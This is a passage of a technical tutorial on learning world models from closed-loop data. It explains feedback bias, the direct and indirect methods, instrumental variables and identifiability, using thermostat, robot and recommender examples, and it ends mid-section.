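# Learning world models from data an agent's own policy produced

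## Feedback loops, policies and the data they leave behind

Closed-loop identification means estimating how a system responds to actions, using records made while a feedback rule chose those actions. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s. Any robot, recommender system or other agent that learns about the world from the results of its own behaviour also faces it, and the difficulty appears even in a house with a thermostat.

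Suppose a log records a room's temperature and its heater's power every hour. Before dawn the room is at 17 degrees and the heater runs at full power. By mid-afternoon the sun has warmed the room to 22 degrees and the heater is off. Power is high when the room is cold because a thermostat turns the heater up in response to cold. A reader who doesn't know about the thermostat could mistake its rule for the heater's effect on the room, and conclude that heating cools rooms. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general result that, in a simple loop, methods that assume no direction of cause return the inverse of the feedback instead of the system.

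The better a thermostat holds a house at a steady temperature, the harder it is to see the heater's effect in the data. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* (2022) describes a house whose heating and air conditioning keep it at 72 degrees Fahrenheit despite sun, wind and open doors. A log of that house would show no correlation between the indoor temperature and how much the heating and air conditioning ran, even though they control the temperature.

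Cosma Shalizi's *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a case where regression succeeds. Each morning a householder measures the outdoor temperature and sets the heating or cooling to match, slightly imprecisely. Regressing indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the setting correctly shows that the two have equal and opposite effects. This works because the data include the outdoor temperature and the householder is imprecise. If the householder were exact, the setting would be a fixed function of the outdoor temperature, and no regression could separate their effects.

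The house illustrates the basic terms. The *system* is the part of the world that responds to the agent's actions, here the room. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, here the thermostat's rule. A *disturbance* is any unmeasured influence on the outcome other than the action, such as a door left open. *Closed-loop data* are records made while actions depended on earlier outcomes, as in the log. A *probing signal* is variation added to the actions that is independent of the disturbance. For example, the householder could toss a coin every hour and turn the heater slightly up or down depending on the result. Any difference in temperature between heads and tails would then, on average, be caused by the heater, because the coin tosses are independent of the weather.

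A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will follow from each possible action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. It distinguishes models that take the action as an input from passive ones that learn regularities in what they observe. The distinction matters here because a passive model of the thermostat log could forecast the room's temperature very well, having learned that cold rooms soon get warmer, but be useless for predicting the temperature on a night with the heater off.

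### The running example

One small system is enough to carry most of the theory:

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t) + e(t)

u(t) = −k y(t) + r(t)

Here y(t) is the measured state at step t, u(t) is the action, and e(t) is the disturbance, which has variance 1. The gain k sets how strongly the policy reacts to the state, and r(t) is an optional probing signal.

For a robot arm that has to hold a joint at a set angle, y is the deviation from that angle and u is the motor command. The 0.9 means that nine tenths of a deviation would remain one step later if the motor did nothing, and the 0.5 means that one unit of command moves the joint by half a unit. The term e is the effect of bumps and changes in friction, k is the stiffness of the correction, and r would be small random changes that an engineer adds to the command.

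For a recommender system, y could be a user's interest in some topic, measured from its usual level, and u the amount by which the topic's share of the feed departs from normal. Interest then fades by a tenth per session if the feed stays neutral, an extra unit of exposure raises it by half a unit, and e is everything else that reaches the user, from news to friends. A probing signal r would be a random variation in what the feed shows. The sign of k is likely to differ from the robot's. The arm pushes against a deviation, so k is positive, while a recommender that shows more of what a user already likes has a negative k. Putting the policy into the first equation gives

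y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5k) y(t) + 0.5 r(t) + e(t),

and once k drops below −0.2 the factor in front of y(t) exceeds 1. Interest would then grow without limit, or rather until the linear equation stopped describing the user.

Someone who doesn't know the values 0.9 and 0.5 has to estimate them from records of y and u. The standard method is *least squares*, which predicts each next state as a y(t) + b u(t) and finds the a and b that give the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. Zhu describes the same procedure, with matrices in place of single numbers, as the basic way to learn unknown linear dynamics.

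Fitting the next state to the action alone, without the current state, reproduces the thermostat reader's mistake. With k = 1 and r = 0, the action is u(t) = −y(t), so the closed loop obeys y(t+1) = 0.4 y(t) + e(t) = −0.4 u(t) + e(t). Least squares therefore gives an effect of about −0.4, although the true effect is +0.5. At k = 1.8, the factor 0.9 − 0.5k is zero and the same regression shows no effect, as with the very good thermostat.

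More data would not remove the gap of 0.9 between −0.4 and the true value. The estimate typically misses −0.4 by about 0.09 after 100 steps and by about 0.009 after 10,000. This scatter is *sampling error*, which shrinks with more data. The gap is *asymptotic bias*, the error that remains however much data we collect. An estimator that converges to the true value is *consistent*.

Ordinary error bars measure only random scatter, so a biased estimate can look very precise. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students use 10,000 closed-loop measurements to estimate how strongly a system responds at each frequency. One common method produces a peak near 1 radian per second with low estimated uncertainty. The true system has no such peak; it comes from noise passing through the feedback loop.

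The kind of noise in the loop also matters. *White noise* is unpredictable from its own past, and e in the running example is white. *Coloured noise* is partly predictable. For example, a cold front that chills the house this hour will probably chill it in the next. This predictability causes a statistical problem under feedback, because the action u(t) depends on y(t), which contains every disturbance up to e(t−1). If the noise is white, those past disturbances carry no information about e(t), so the action is unrelated to e(t). If the noise is coloured, the two are correlated, and least squares can attribute an effect of the weather to the action. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping, gives the correlation between action and past noise as the reason several methods that work well without feedback go wrong with it.

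### Two vocabularies for one loop

Control engineering and machine learning have different words for most of this, and Dimitri Bertsekas's *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary for readers trained in only one of the two fields. The signs differ too, because reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, maximises reward, while control minimises cost. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines reward and cost as negatives of each other. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise equates the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it, with the negative of what control engineers call cost-to-go.

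| Control engineering | Machine learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, process | Environment | The system that responds to the actions |
| Controller, regulator | Policy | The rule that turns observations into actions |
| Control input | Action | What the agent does at each step |
| Cost | Negative reward | What the agent tries to keep low |
| System identification | Learning a world model or dynamics model | Estimating how the system responds |
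| Dither, extra input | Exploration noise | Variation added to the actions |

The terms used in control and reinforcement learning do not match exactly. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022) pairs the controller with the agent and keeps "policy" for the control law, whereas *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* uses "feedback controller" and "policy" for the same thing. This difference does not matter as long as the controller only applies the control law. The word "learning" is more likely to mislead. In Bertsekas's glossary it means solving a decision problem without a model, so an agent that learns in this sense may have no world model. Agents usually add exploration noise to find better actions, and it counts as a probing signal only if it is independent of the disturbance.

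### Why the loop usually stays closed

The obvious remedy is to switch the thermostat off for a week, set the heater at random, and learn from the resulting log. Engineers call this an open-loop experiment, but they often cannot run one.

Some systems are unstable without control. Gustavsson and colleagues studied one such system, a metal ball that rolls freely along a bar tilted by a motor. The ball soon falls off if the bar is not controlled, so they kept a simple controller running. They varied its target so that the ball rolled from one end of the bar to the other, and recorded the tilt and the ball's position every 0.04 seconds for 20 seconds. The model they obtained from these closed-loop records agreed with the known physics (tilt sets acceleration) over a wide range of frequencies, though not at very low ones.

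In other settings, an open-loop experiment is possible but expensive. According to Linköping University, the most common reason for having closed-loop data is that someone recorded it during normal operation, in a factory, a heating network or a waterworks, where the controller runs day and night and turning it off costs a lot. Recommender systems are in a similar position, since an open-loop experiment would mean showing users a feed that ignores what they like.

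In economies and living bodies, feedback is part of the system under study, and nobody can remove it. A central bank, for example, acts because it expects a recession. Slime Mold Time Mold points out that if the bank did this optimally, its operations would show no relationship with output, just as the furnace shows none with the temperature of the house.

Closed-loop data can yield a model comparable to one learned from open-loop data. Gustavsson and colleagues compared two runs of a fully loaded supertanker of 255,000 tons deadweight in the Indian Ocean. In the 78-minute open-loop run, no regulator corrected the heading. In the 59-minute closed-loop run, a proportional regulator steered, and the experimenters added a disturbance to the rudder so that they could identify the rudder's effect. The rudder's variance was about four times as large in the closed-loop run and the heading's variance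 only a quarter as large, so the ship kept a better course. The two runs produced comparable models with comparable estimated accuracy. This is only one pair of runs on one ship, but it suggests that feedback does not by itself ruin the data. The added disturbance is important, though, because it means the closed-loop run was not a record of ordinary steering.

### From Akaike to Forssell and Ljung

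Gevers, in *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, dates the field's start within control engineering to 1965, when Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin published a maximum-likelihood method for estimating a system's parameters from its inputs and outputs. The usual technique at the time, cross-spectral analysis, compares input and output frequency by frequency and requires the input to be independent of the noise, a condition that feedback violates. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike discussed this problem in 1967. A year later, his *On the use of a linear model for the identification of feedback systems* addressed it by fitting a linear predictor with ordinary least squares and deriving the system's response from that. The essential step was to let past inputs affect present outputs but not the reverse. Engineers soon applied Akaike's ideas, for example to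 the computer control of a cement kiln.

Gevers recalls that closed-loop systems were still among the open questions in a widely read survey of 1971. Ivar Gustavsson, Lennart Ljung and Torsten Söderström, all doctoral students of Åström's, then surveyed the problem for a 1976 symposium in Tbilisi. They attributed the confusion in the literature to the failure of certain common methods under feedback. Prediction-error methods, which choose the model whose one-step forecasts come closest to the recorded data, give correct estimates in several feedback cases even when the analyst ignores the feedback, and feedback does not necessarily make those estimates less accurate.

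Other researchers added results on when feedback data can determine a system into the early 1980s, but their focus stayed narrow. By Gevers's account, researchers in the 1970s had studied only when estimates converge to the true parameters, assuming that the true system was among the candidate models. Most engineers continued to avoid closed-loop experiments until the late 1980s. The subject widened from about 1978, when researchers began to treat a model as an approximation and to study how it errs when no candidate is exactly right, which is the usual condition of any learned world model. It widened again around 1990, when engineers started to build models specifically for designing the next controller and found that data from a running loop could suit that purpose better than open-loop data. Urban Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brought the methods into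 a single framework for prediction-error estimation.

### Three questions about any closed loop

With enough data, the estimate may settle on 0.9 and 0.5, or it may be biased and settle on other values, as the thermostat reader's estimate did.

If k never changes and r is zero, the data can't determine a unique model. The action is always the same multiple of the state, so many pairs of coefficients predict the log equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't rule any of them out.

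An agent that refits its model each time its policy improves may have less informative data to learn from every time. In the running example without probing, the variance of the state is about 5.3 when k = 0, about 1.2 when k = 1, and 1 when k = 1.8, where the state consists only of the latest disturbance. People normally install a controller to reduce that variance, but Gustavsson and colleagues observed that the information in the measurements normally falls along with it.

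## How feedback biases an estimate and how to correct it

Under feedback, part of every action is a response to the disturbance, so an analyst who relates outcomes to actions can credit the disturbance's effect to the action. The arithmetic is simplest in a loop without memory, where action and outcome settle within the same period:

y = b u + v

u = −k y + r

Here b is the effect we want to estimate, v is the disturbance (with variance w), and r is the probing signal (with variance s). An hourly log of a thermostat that adjusts the heater every minute roughly fits this setup, because by the end of each hour the heater has already responded to that hour's cold.

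Both equations hold at once, so we have to solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives y(1 + bk) = b r + v, and so

y = (b r + v) / (1 + bk)

u = (r − k v) / (1 + bk)

The term −kv in the action causes the trouble. With unlimited data, the least-squares slope of y on u converges to the covariance of u and y divided by the variance of u. The cross terms between r and v vanish because the two are independent, the factor (1 + bk)² cancels, and what remains is

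(b s − k w) / (s + k² w).

With b = 0.5, k = 1 and w = 1 the results are:

| Variance of the probing signal, s | Share of the action's variance due to the disturbance | Least-squares estimate (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.485 |

The estimate is a weighted average of the true effect, b, and −1/k. The weights are the shares of the action's variance that come from the probing signal and the disturbance, respectively. At s = 9, for example, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. Without probing, u is exactly −ky, so y is exactly −u/k, and the regression recovers the inverse of the policy, with slope −1/k. This is the simplest case of Gustavsson and colleagues' result for methods that assume no direction of cause.

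The bias shrinks slowly as the variance of the probing signal increases. The gap between the estimate and the truth is 1.5/(s + 1), where s is the variance of the probing signal divided by the variance of the disturbance. Reducing the gap to 0.01 therefore takes a probing signal with 149 times the variance of the disturbance.

The direction of the error depends on the policy. A policy that counteracts deviations makes its actions look weak or even harmful. If the policy amplifies deviations, as a recommender with k = −1 would, the formula gives 1 without probing and 0.75 at s = 1. The regression then attributes to the recommendations interest that the user had anyway.

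Economists face the same problem when they estimate supply and demand. The demand curve gives the quantity people buy at each price, the supply curve gives the price sellers ask for each quantity, and market records contain only the points where the two curves cross. If only demand shifts from year to year, those points trace out the supply curve, and someone who regresses quantity on price may mistake it for the demand curve. If both curves shift, the regression gives a mixture of the two. Trygve Haavelmo showed in 1943 that least squares is in general biased when it fits one of a set of simultaneous equations on its own. The static loop is such a set, with the policy as its second equation.

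### The same bias at each frequency

Engineers often describe a linear system by its frequency response, meaning how much it amplifies and delays a sine wave of each frequency. Spectral analysis estimates this response by dividing the cross-spectrum of output and input, which is their covariance broken down by frequency, by the spectrum of the input. The static calculation then repeats itself at every frequency. Write G₀ for the true response, F for the feedback part of the policy, F* for its complex conjugate, and Φr and Φv for the spectra of the probing signal and the disturbance. The estimate converges to

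(G₀ Φr − F* Φv) / (Φr + |F|² Φv).

*On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) gives this formula with a plus sign in the denominator. The corresponding slide in Enqvist's Linköping lecture has a minus sign, which must be a misprint. The denominator is proportional to the spectrum of the action, and the probing signal and the disturbance both add power to that spectrum. Enqvist's own formula for the spectrum has a plus sign. With a minus sign, the formula would divide by zero for the static loop at s = 1.

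Because the weights change with frequency, one estimate can be right in some bands and wrong in others. It approaches G₀ where the probing signal dominates and −1/F where the disturbance dominates. This explains how the Linköping students could find, with high confidence, a sharp peak at a frequency where the true system had none. Evers and colleagues saw a large error of the same kind on two electric motors joined by a flexible coupling when they divided the spectra directly and ignored the feedback loop.

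*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) gives the bias for systems with any number of inputs and outputs. Least squares converges to the true response plus a bias term, which is the cross-spectrum of disturbance and action divided by the spectrum of the action. In the static loop with the numbers above, this term is −1.5/(s + 1).

### When feedback does no harm

In the running example, y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t) + e(t), ordinary least squares is consistent despite the feedback, because e is white noise and so e(t) is independent of y(t) and u(t).

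The error of the least-squares estimate is the inverse of a matrix times a vector. The matrix holds the average products of y(t) and u(t) with themselves and each other, and the vector holds the average products of e(t) with y(t) and with u(t). The vector tends to zero as data accumulate, so the error also goes to zero under any stabilising policy, provided the matrix remains invertible in the limit. A fixed k without probing does not meet this condition. With k = 1, s = 1 and 10,000 steps, the estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 are typically off by about 0.013 and 0.010.

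The static loop behaves differently because it has no delay. The action responds to the same disturbance that is moving the outcome, so even white noise causes bias. With a one-step delay, the policy can respond only to past disturbances, which cause bias only if they help predict the present one. Recording more often can therefore sometimes remove the bias. In a log with a row for every minute, a cold draught and the heater's response to it appear in separate rows, while hourly averages combine them.

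The thermostat reader's estimate of −0.4 had another cause. That regression left out the current state, so its disturbance was 0.9 y(t) + e(t), everything except the action term, and the policy responded to most of it. Feedback biases an estimate only when the policy reacts to a disturbance that the model leaves out or describes wrongly. For example, the weather can bias the estimate if a householder looks outside before setting the heater and the log doesn't record the weather.

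Coloured noise is the most common case. Suppose that half of each disturbance in the running example carries over to the next step, so that d(t) = 0.5 d(t−1) + e(t) replaces e(t). With k = 1 and s = 1, least squares then estimates the coefficient of the state as about 1.21 instead of 0.9. The state y(t) contains d(t−1), half of which is still present in d(t), so least squares attributes the persistence of the disturbance to the system itself. Anyone planning with this model would expect deviations to grow when no control is applied, although they actually die out.

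The coefficient of the action stays at 0.5 in this example because, once the regression accounts for y(t), the only variation left in the action is r(t), which is unrelated to the disturbance. The coefficient would not stay at 0.5 if the policy also responded to older outcomes or if the probing signal were persistent.

Coloured noise also biases this regression without feedback, but much less. With k = 0, the same calculation gives 0.96. Feedback makes the error about five times larger, mainly because it cuts the variance of the state from about 20 to 2.7, so the covariance between the noise and the state shifts the estimate more.

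### Modelling the disturbance

One remedy is to describe the persistence of the disturbance explicitly. Subtracting half of the previous step's equation from the current one gives

y(t+1) = 1.4 y(t) − 0.45 y(t−1) + 0.5 u(t) − 0.25 u(t−1) + e(t).

The remaining noise is white, so least squares with these four terms is consistent again.

This is a simple case of the *direct method*, which fits a model to the recorded actions and outcomes as if there were no feedback. The analyst doesn't need to know r or the policy, however complicated the policy is. Enqvist gives two conditions for the method to be consistent when it minimises one-step prediction errors. The data must be informative, and the model must be flexible enough to describe both the system and the disturbance.

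The second condition is much stricter than its counterpart without feedback. In an open-loop experiment, an engineer who models the system and the noise separately can use a crude noise model and still get the system right. Enqvist's expression for the bias of the direct method makes the difference plain. At each frequency the model of the system approaches G₀ + B, where

|B|² = (λ₀ / Φu) × (Φuᵉ / Φu) × |H₀ − H|².

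H₀ is the filter that turns white noise of variance λ₀ into the actual disturbance, and H is the model's version of that filter. Φu is the spectrum of the action, and Φuᵉ is the part of it that the disturbance causes through the feedback. The bias is therefore small wherever at least one of the following is small:

- the error of the noise model, |H₀ − H|;
- the share of the action that comes from feedback, Φuᵉ/Φu;
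- the noise relative to the action, λ₀/Φu.

In an open-loop experiment the feedback share is zero, so the noise model's error doesn't matter. Under feedback, stronger probing reduces the bias by lowering both the feedback share of the action's variance and the ratio of noise to action. In the running example with k = 1, raising s from 1 to 9 cuts the share from 48% to 9% and the ratio from 0.40 to 0.08. The formula assumes a delay somewhere in the loop, so it doesn't strictly cover the static loop. But setting |H₀ − H| to 1, as though the model had missed the current disturbance, reproduces the static bias of 1.5/(s + 1) exactly.

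Enqvist shows the effect of the noise model using 10,000 closed-loop samples from a first-order system with second-order noise. An *output-error* model predicts the outcome from the actions alone and treats everything else as white measurement noise. Even with the correct system order, its estimate of the frequency response was clearly biased. A *Box-Jenkins* model describes the system in the same way but adds a separate filter for the noise. With the correct orders, it gave an accurate frequency response from the same data. The two models differ only in how they describe the noise, so the bias must come from the output-error model's incorrect noise description.

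In practice the engineer doesn't know the correct orders. Enqvist's alternative is a least-squares regression on many past outcomes and actions, in this example 50 outcomes and 100 actions. Such a regression can approximate any linear system and any linear noise filter if its length grows with the amount of data, but more slowly. The result here was fairly accurate, and reducing it to a first-order model improved it. A long regression thus doesn't require knowledge of the noise, but it needs more data because each extra coefficient adds random error.

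### Using a known policy

The *indirect method* avoids the disturbance by regressing the outcome on the probing signal instead of the action. Nobody in the loop influences r, so this is an open-loop problem. In the static loop the slope of y on r is

g = b / (1 + bk) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

This slope is the combined response of system and policy. Solving for b removes the policy's part:

b = g / (1 − g k) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5.

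Any method that works on open-loop data also works for the regression, and a crude noise model causes no lasting error. But the analyst must have recorded r and must know the policy. If k is 1 and the analyst believes it is 0.8, the second step gives 0.45. For small mistakes, the error in b is about b² times the error in k, so the method is more sensitive to these mistakes when actions have strong effects. With b = 5, the same wrong belief about k would give an estimate of 2.5, half the true value.

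Knowing the policy can be hard, even for the engineer who designed it. Enqvist warns that saturation causes errors about what the policy is. A heater already at full power doesn't respond to a further drop in temperature, whatever its controller's formula prescribes.

The direct and indirect methods are more closely related than they look. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, showed how to parameterise the noise model so that the direct method's bias disappears. The static loop shows the idea in one line. The direct method picks b to minimise the average square of y − b u. Since u = −ky + r, that residual equals (1 + bk) y − b r. Dividing it by (1 + bk) gives

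y − [b / (1 + bk)] r,

which is the residual of the indirect method. At s = 1, minimising the undivided residual gives −0.25 and minimising the divided one gives 0.5. The division amounts to a noise model that includes the effect of the feedback on the disturbance.

*Closed-loop identification revisited* extended this view to most of the methods then in use. These methods differ in how they parameterise the system and the noise, so one general convergence theory covers them. Choosing a method therefore means choosing what to assume about the disturbance and the policy.

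### Using the probing signal alone

If the analyst has recorded r but doesn't know the policy, it is still possible to recover b. Take the covariance of r with both sides of y = b u + v. Because r is independent of v, the last term vanishes and

cov(r, y) = b cov(r, u), so b = cov(r, y) / cov(r, u).

In the static loop, the two covariances are s/3 and 2s/3, so their ratio is 0.5 at any probing strength above zero. The derivation doesn't use the policy's equation, so it also holds for a nonlinear policy, as long as r still moves the action on average.

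A variable like r, which influences the outcome only through the action, is called an *instrument*, and the ratio is the simplest *instrumental-variable* estimate. Local weather can be an instrument in a grain market, because a bad harvest shifts the supply curve and leaves demand roughly unchanged. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* gives a version of this estimate for each frequency, using cross-spectra instead of covariances.

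*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected probing signal in the same way to estimate a system's response over many time steps, for both stable and unstable systems. Feedback carries the effect of each probing signal into later actions, but not earlier ones. The matrix of covariances between probing signals and actions is therefore block triangular, and the analyst can invert it despite the feedback.

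*Joint input-output* methods obtain the same ratio by treating the action and the outcome as two outputs of one larger system driven by r and by noise. In the static loop, the response of y to r is 1/3 and the response of u to r is 2/3, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.5. Evers and colleagues recommend this division for motion systems because the alternative, inferring the system from u and the policy, requires exact knowledge of the controller, which is often unavailable.

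The *two-stage* method avoids dividing one estimated model by another. The first stage regresses u on r and keeps only the predicted part, here (2/3) r, which removes everything the disturbance contributed to the action. The second stage regresses y on this cleaned action and again finds a slope of 0.5. On Enqvist's 10,000 samples, a two-stage fit with an output-error model in its second stage was accurate, although the same kind of model had failed when applied directly. The two-stage fit worked because the input to its second stage no longer contained any of the noise.

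All these methods need a record of r. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, allows r to be either the controller's reference signal or noise that enters the controller, so it doesn't have to be injected for the purpose. Changes to a thermostat's target temperature would work if the household makes them for reasons unrelated to the weather, but not if it raises the target whenever it expects a cold night, because r then depends on the disturbance.

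If the log lacks r, an analyst who knows the policy can reconstruct r as u + k y, but this is risky because the analyst's value of k may be wrong. If the analyst believes k is 0.8 when it is 1, the reconstructed signal contains some of the outcome and therefore some of the disturbance. At s = 1, using this signal as an instrument gives an estimate of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.45 the indirect method gives with the same error.

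### How accurate the remedies are

With N observations, the variance of the ratio estimate in the static loop is about 2.25/(N s). At s = 1 and N = 10,000, the ratio estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.015. Ordinary least squares gives −0.25, with a standard error of 0.0075. Its standard error is half as large, but its estimate is 100 standard errors away from the true value of 0.5.

The indirect method has the same variance of 2.25/(N s), and this is no coincidence. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, compared the direct method with several modern indirect ones, including the two-stage method. For large models and much larger data sets, they found the same variance for all of them, namely

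(n / N) × Φv / Φuʳ,

where n is the order of the model and Φuʳ is the part of the action's spectrum that comes from the probing signal. The action may vary a great deal because of feedback, but that variation doesn't make the estimate of the system more accurate.

The one exception is that the action's whole spectrum counts if the analyst knows the noise model exactly. Gevers and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

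The direct method reaches the common variance only if its noise model can describe the true disturbance, while the indirect methods reach it even with a fixed, wrong noise model. Enqvist nevertheless lists lower accuracy as a disadvantage of the indirect, joint and two-stage methods. The two judgements are compatible because Gevers and colleagues let the model order grow without limit, which hides differences that matter in small models. In the running example with k = 1 and s = 1, direct least squares estimates the 0.5 with a variance of about 1/N. The simple ratio, which uses only r(t), u(t) and y(t+1), has a variance of about 2.2/N because it leaves the contribution of the current state in the noise.

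The minimum-variance instrumental-variable estimator requires exact knowledge of the noise model (Gilson and Van den Hof, 2005, *Instrumental variable methods for closed-loop system identification*). With instrumental variables, an incorrect noise model makes the estimate less precise, whereas with the direct method it would bias the estimate.

A tightly controlled system is harder to estimate with any of these methods. The 2.25 in the static loop is (1 + bk)². With k = 10 it becomes 36, so the same precision takes 16 times as much data. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derived the corresponding result for individual frequencies without assuming a long record or normally distributed noise. Accuracy is poor in the frequency bands where the controller suppresses disturbances well.

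They also point out that when an estimate is a ratio, its variance in a finite sample may be infinite even though the estimator is consistent, because noise can bring the denominator close to zero. In the static loop with s = 0.01 and N = 100, the covariance between r and u has an expected value and a standard deviation of about 0.0067 each. The denominator would therefore have the wrong sign in roughly one experiment out of six, and the formula 2.25/(N s) means little here. Taking the arithmetic mean of the estimates from several experiments doesn't help, but their geometric mean generally has a finite variance, except at frequency zero.

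An open-loop experiment always gives a model whose variance is no higher than that from a closed-loop experiment with the same input spectrum. Gevers and colleagues add that a closed-loop experiment can still be better for designing a controller. If the design uses both the system model and the noise model, a closed-loop experiment minimises the variance of the resulting controller, because the errors in the two models are correlated and partly offset each other. If the design uses only the system model, open-loop data remain best.

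Analysts who overlook feedback may also overestimate how much information their data contain. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* considers a slow estimator that combines several outputs of a fast control loop. An analyst who counts only the sensors' noise, and not the noise the loop adds, overstates the information in those outputs by a factor of about 10 for a converter and about 100 for a platoon of vehicles.

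### Neural networks in the loop

Most of these results concern linear systems. Researchers at EPFL have recently extended the indirect method to neural networks that model nonlinear systems, first in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025). Their model connects a copy of the known controller in a loop with a trainable network. Without noise, the copy cancels the real controller, and the network only has to learn the map from the probing signal to the outcome. Training therefore fits y to r, as the indirect method does in the static loop, and the built-in copy of the controller performs the inversion.

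The design also rules out models that the controller used during data collection would fail to stabilise. Such models must be wrong, because that controller stabilises the real system. The guarantee comes from using a class of networks that is stable whatever values the weights take, and it provably holds under mild conditions on the controller.

Boroujeni and colleagues took their consistency result, a corollary, from *Closed-loop identification revisited*. It covers only linear systems with linear controllers, and it requires a sufficiently varied probing signal that is independent of the noise and a class of networks that includes the true map. For nonlinear systems, they relied on a linear approximation, which they expected to hold when the signal is much stronger than the noise. They nevertheless described the resulting task as a standard open-loop problem, in which actions are uncorrelated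 with the noise.

In the follow-up, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) claim consistency only for the linear case and show that some bias remains otherwise. For example, suppose a controller squares its measurement. If the true value is x and the measurement noise is v, the controller computes x² + 2xv + v². The middle term averages out but v² does not, so the noise shifts the average action. The remaining bias is of second order, so halving the size of the noise cuts the bias to roughly a quarter. Meroi and colleagues also withdraw the reassurance about strong signals, since a high signal-to-noise ratio alone doesn't make the approximation accurate.

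In the 2025 experiments, a simulated robot moved in a plane under a simple controller. With weak probing, a generic network trained directly on the recorded actions had a mean squared error of 17.7 when the researchers ran it without the controller, compared with 6.7 for the indirect method. With the controller running, the two models explained 99.0% and 99.5% of the variance. A closed-loop test would therefore have shown little difference between them, because a controller that corrects the robot's errors also corrects much of the model's error.

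Meroi and colleagues then varied the strength of coloured measurement noise. They scored models on a scale where 100 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting each trajectory's average. As the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 2, the score of a directly trained model fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect model's score fell only from 86.7 to 60.9. Both models had the same kind of network and the same built-in controller. The direct model's errors also had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual noise, which suggests that it had learned some of the noise as if it were part of the system.

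Another test used an unstable system in which small deviations roughly quadruple at every step without control. In a quarter of 40 training runs, the generic direct method returned a model that the original controller could not stabilise. The indirect method never returned such a model, as the theorem guarantees, and it reproduced the instability. The direct methods trained only with special safeguards, and then they produced models that were stable without control, so someone who trusted these models might switch off a controller the real system needs.

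These comparisons are weaker evidence against the direct method in general than they appear. Both direct competitors are neural networks that simulate whole trajectories from the recorded actions and have no noise model, which makes them similar to the output-error model that failed in Linköping. Enqvist lists the ability to handle unstable systems as an advantage of the direct method, provided that it predicts one step at a time from measured outcomes and the predictor itself is stable. A neural network with a good noise model, trained on one-step predictions, would be a fairer comparison. Meroi and colleagues chose the simulation error because models trained on single steps tend to do badly when they run freely over many steps, as simulation and control design require.

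## When the data can determine the system at all

Bias pulls an estimate towards one wrong value. A log can also fail to single out any value, so that several models remain even with unlimited data and the right estimator. This happens in the running example when the policy keeps a fixed gain and nobody adds a probing signal. With k = 1 and r = 0 the closed loop is

y(t+1) = 0.4 y(t) + e(t),

and the number 0.4 is all that the log reveals about the two coefficients. A model with coefficients a and b predicts a y(t) + b u(t), which under this policy equals (a − b) y(t). Every pair with a − b = 0.4 therefore predicts equally well. The true pair (0.9, 0.5) is one of them, and so are (1.4, 1.0) and (0.4, 0). A system is *identifiable* from a given kind of data when only one model in the class considered fits an unlimited amount of it. Here a whole line of models fits.

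The models' predictions differ as soon as the policy changes. The table gives the factor by which each model multiplies a deviation from one step to the next.

| Model (a, b) | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0 (no control) | k = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5), the true system | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1.4, 1.0) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

According to the second model, deviations would grow without limit if someone switched the controller off. According to the third, the controller has no effect. The data don't even determine the sign of the action's effect, since (0.2, −0.2) also fits. That pair has the smallest coefficients on the line, so gradient descent started from zero would return it, as would a regression with a very small penalty on large coefficients. A programmer who overlooked the problem would get a definite answer and repeat the thermostat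 reader's mistake.

Knowing k does not help, as Gustavsson and colleagues pointed out in their 1976 survey. The log already shows that u(t) + y(t) = 0 at every step. Anyone can add a multiple γ of this zero to the system's equation, which gives

y(t+1) = (0.9 + γ) y(t) + (0.5 + γ) u(t) + e(t).

With γ = 0.5 this is the second model in the table, and with γ = −0.5 it is the third. A better estimation method doesn't help either, because according to the survey, if maximum likelihood can't identify the system, no other method based on the same measurements will. An analyst who chose a poor method or model class can try another on the same log, but one whose experiment was uninformative has to run a new one.

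### Breaking the tie

The simplest remedy is to use a second gain for part of the time. With k = 0.6 the closed-loop coefficient is 0.6, and there are now two equations:

a − b = 0.4

a − 0.6 b = 0.6

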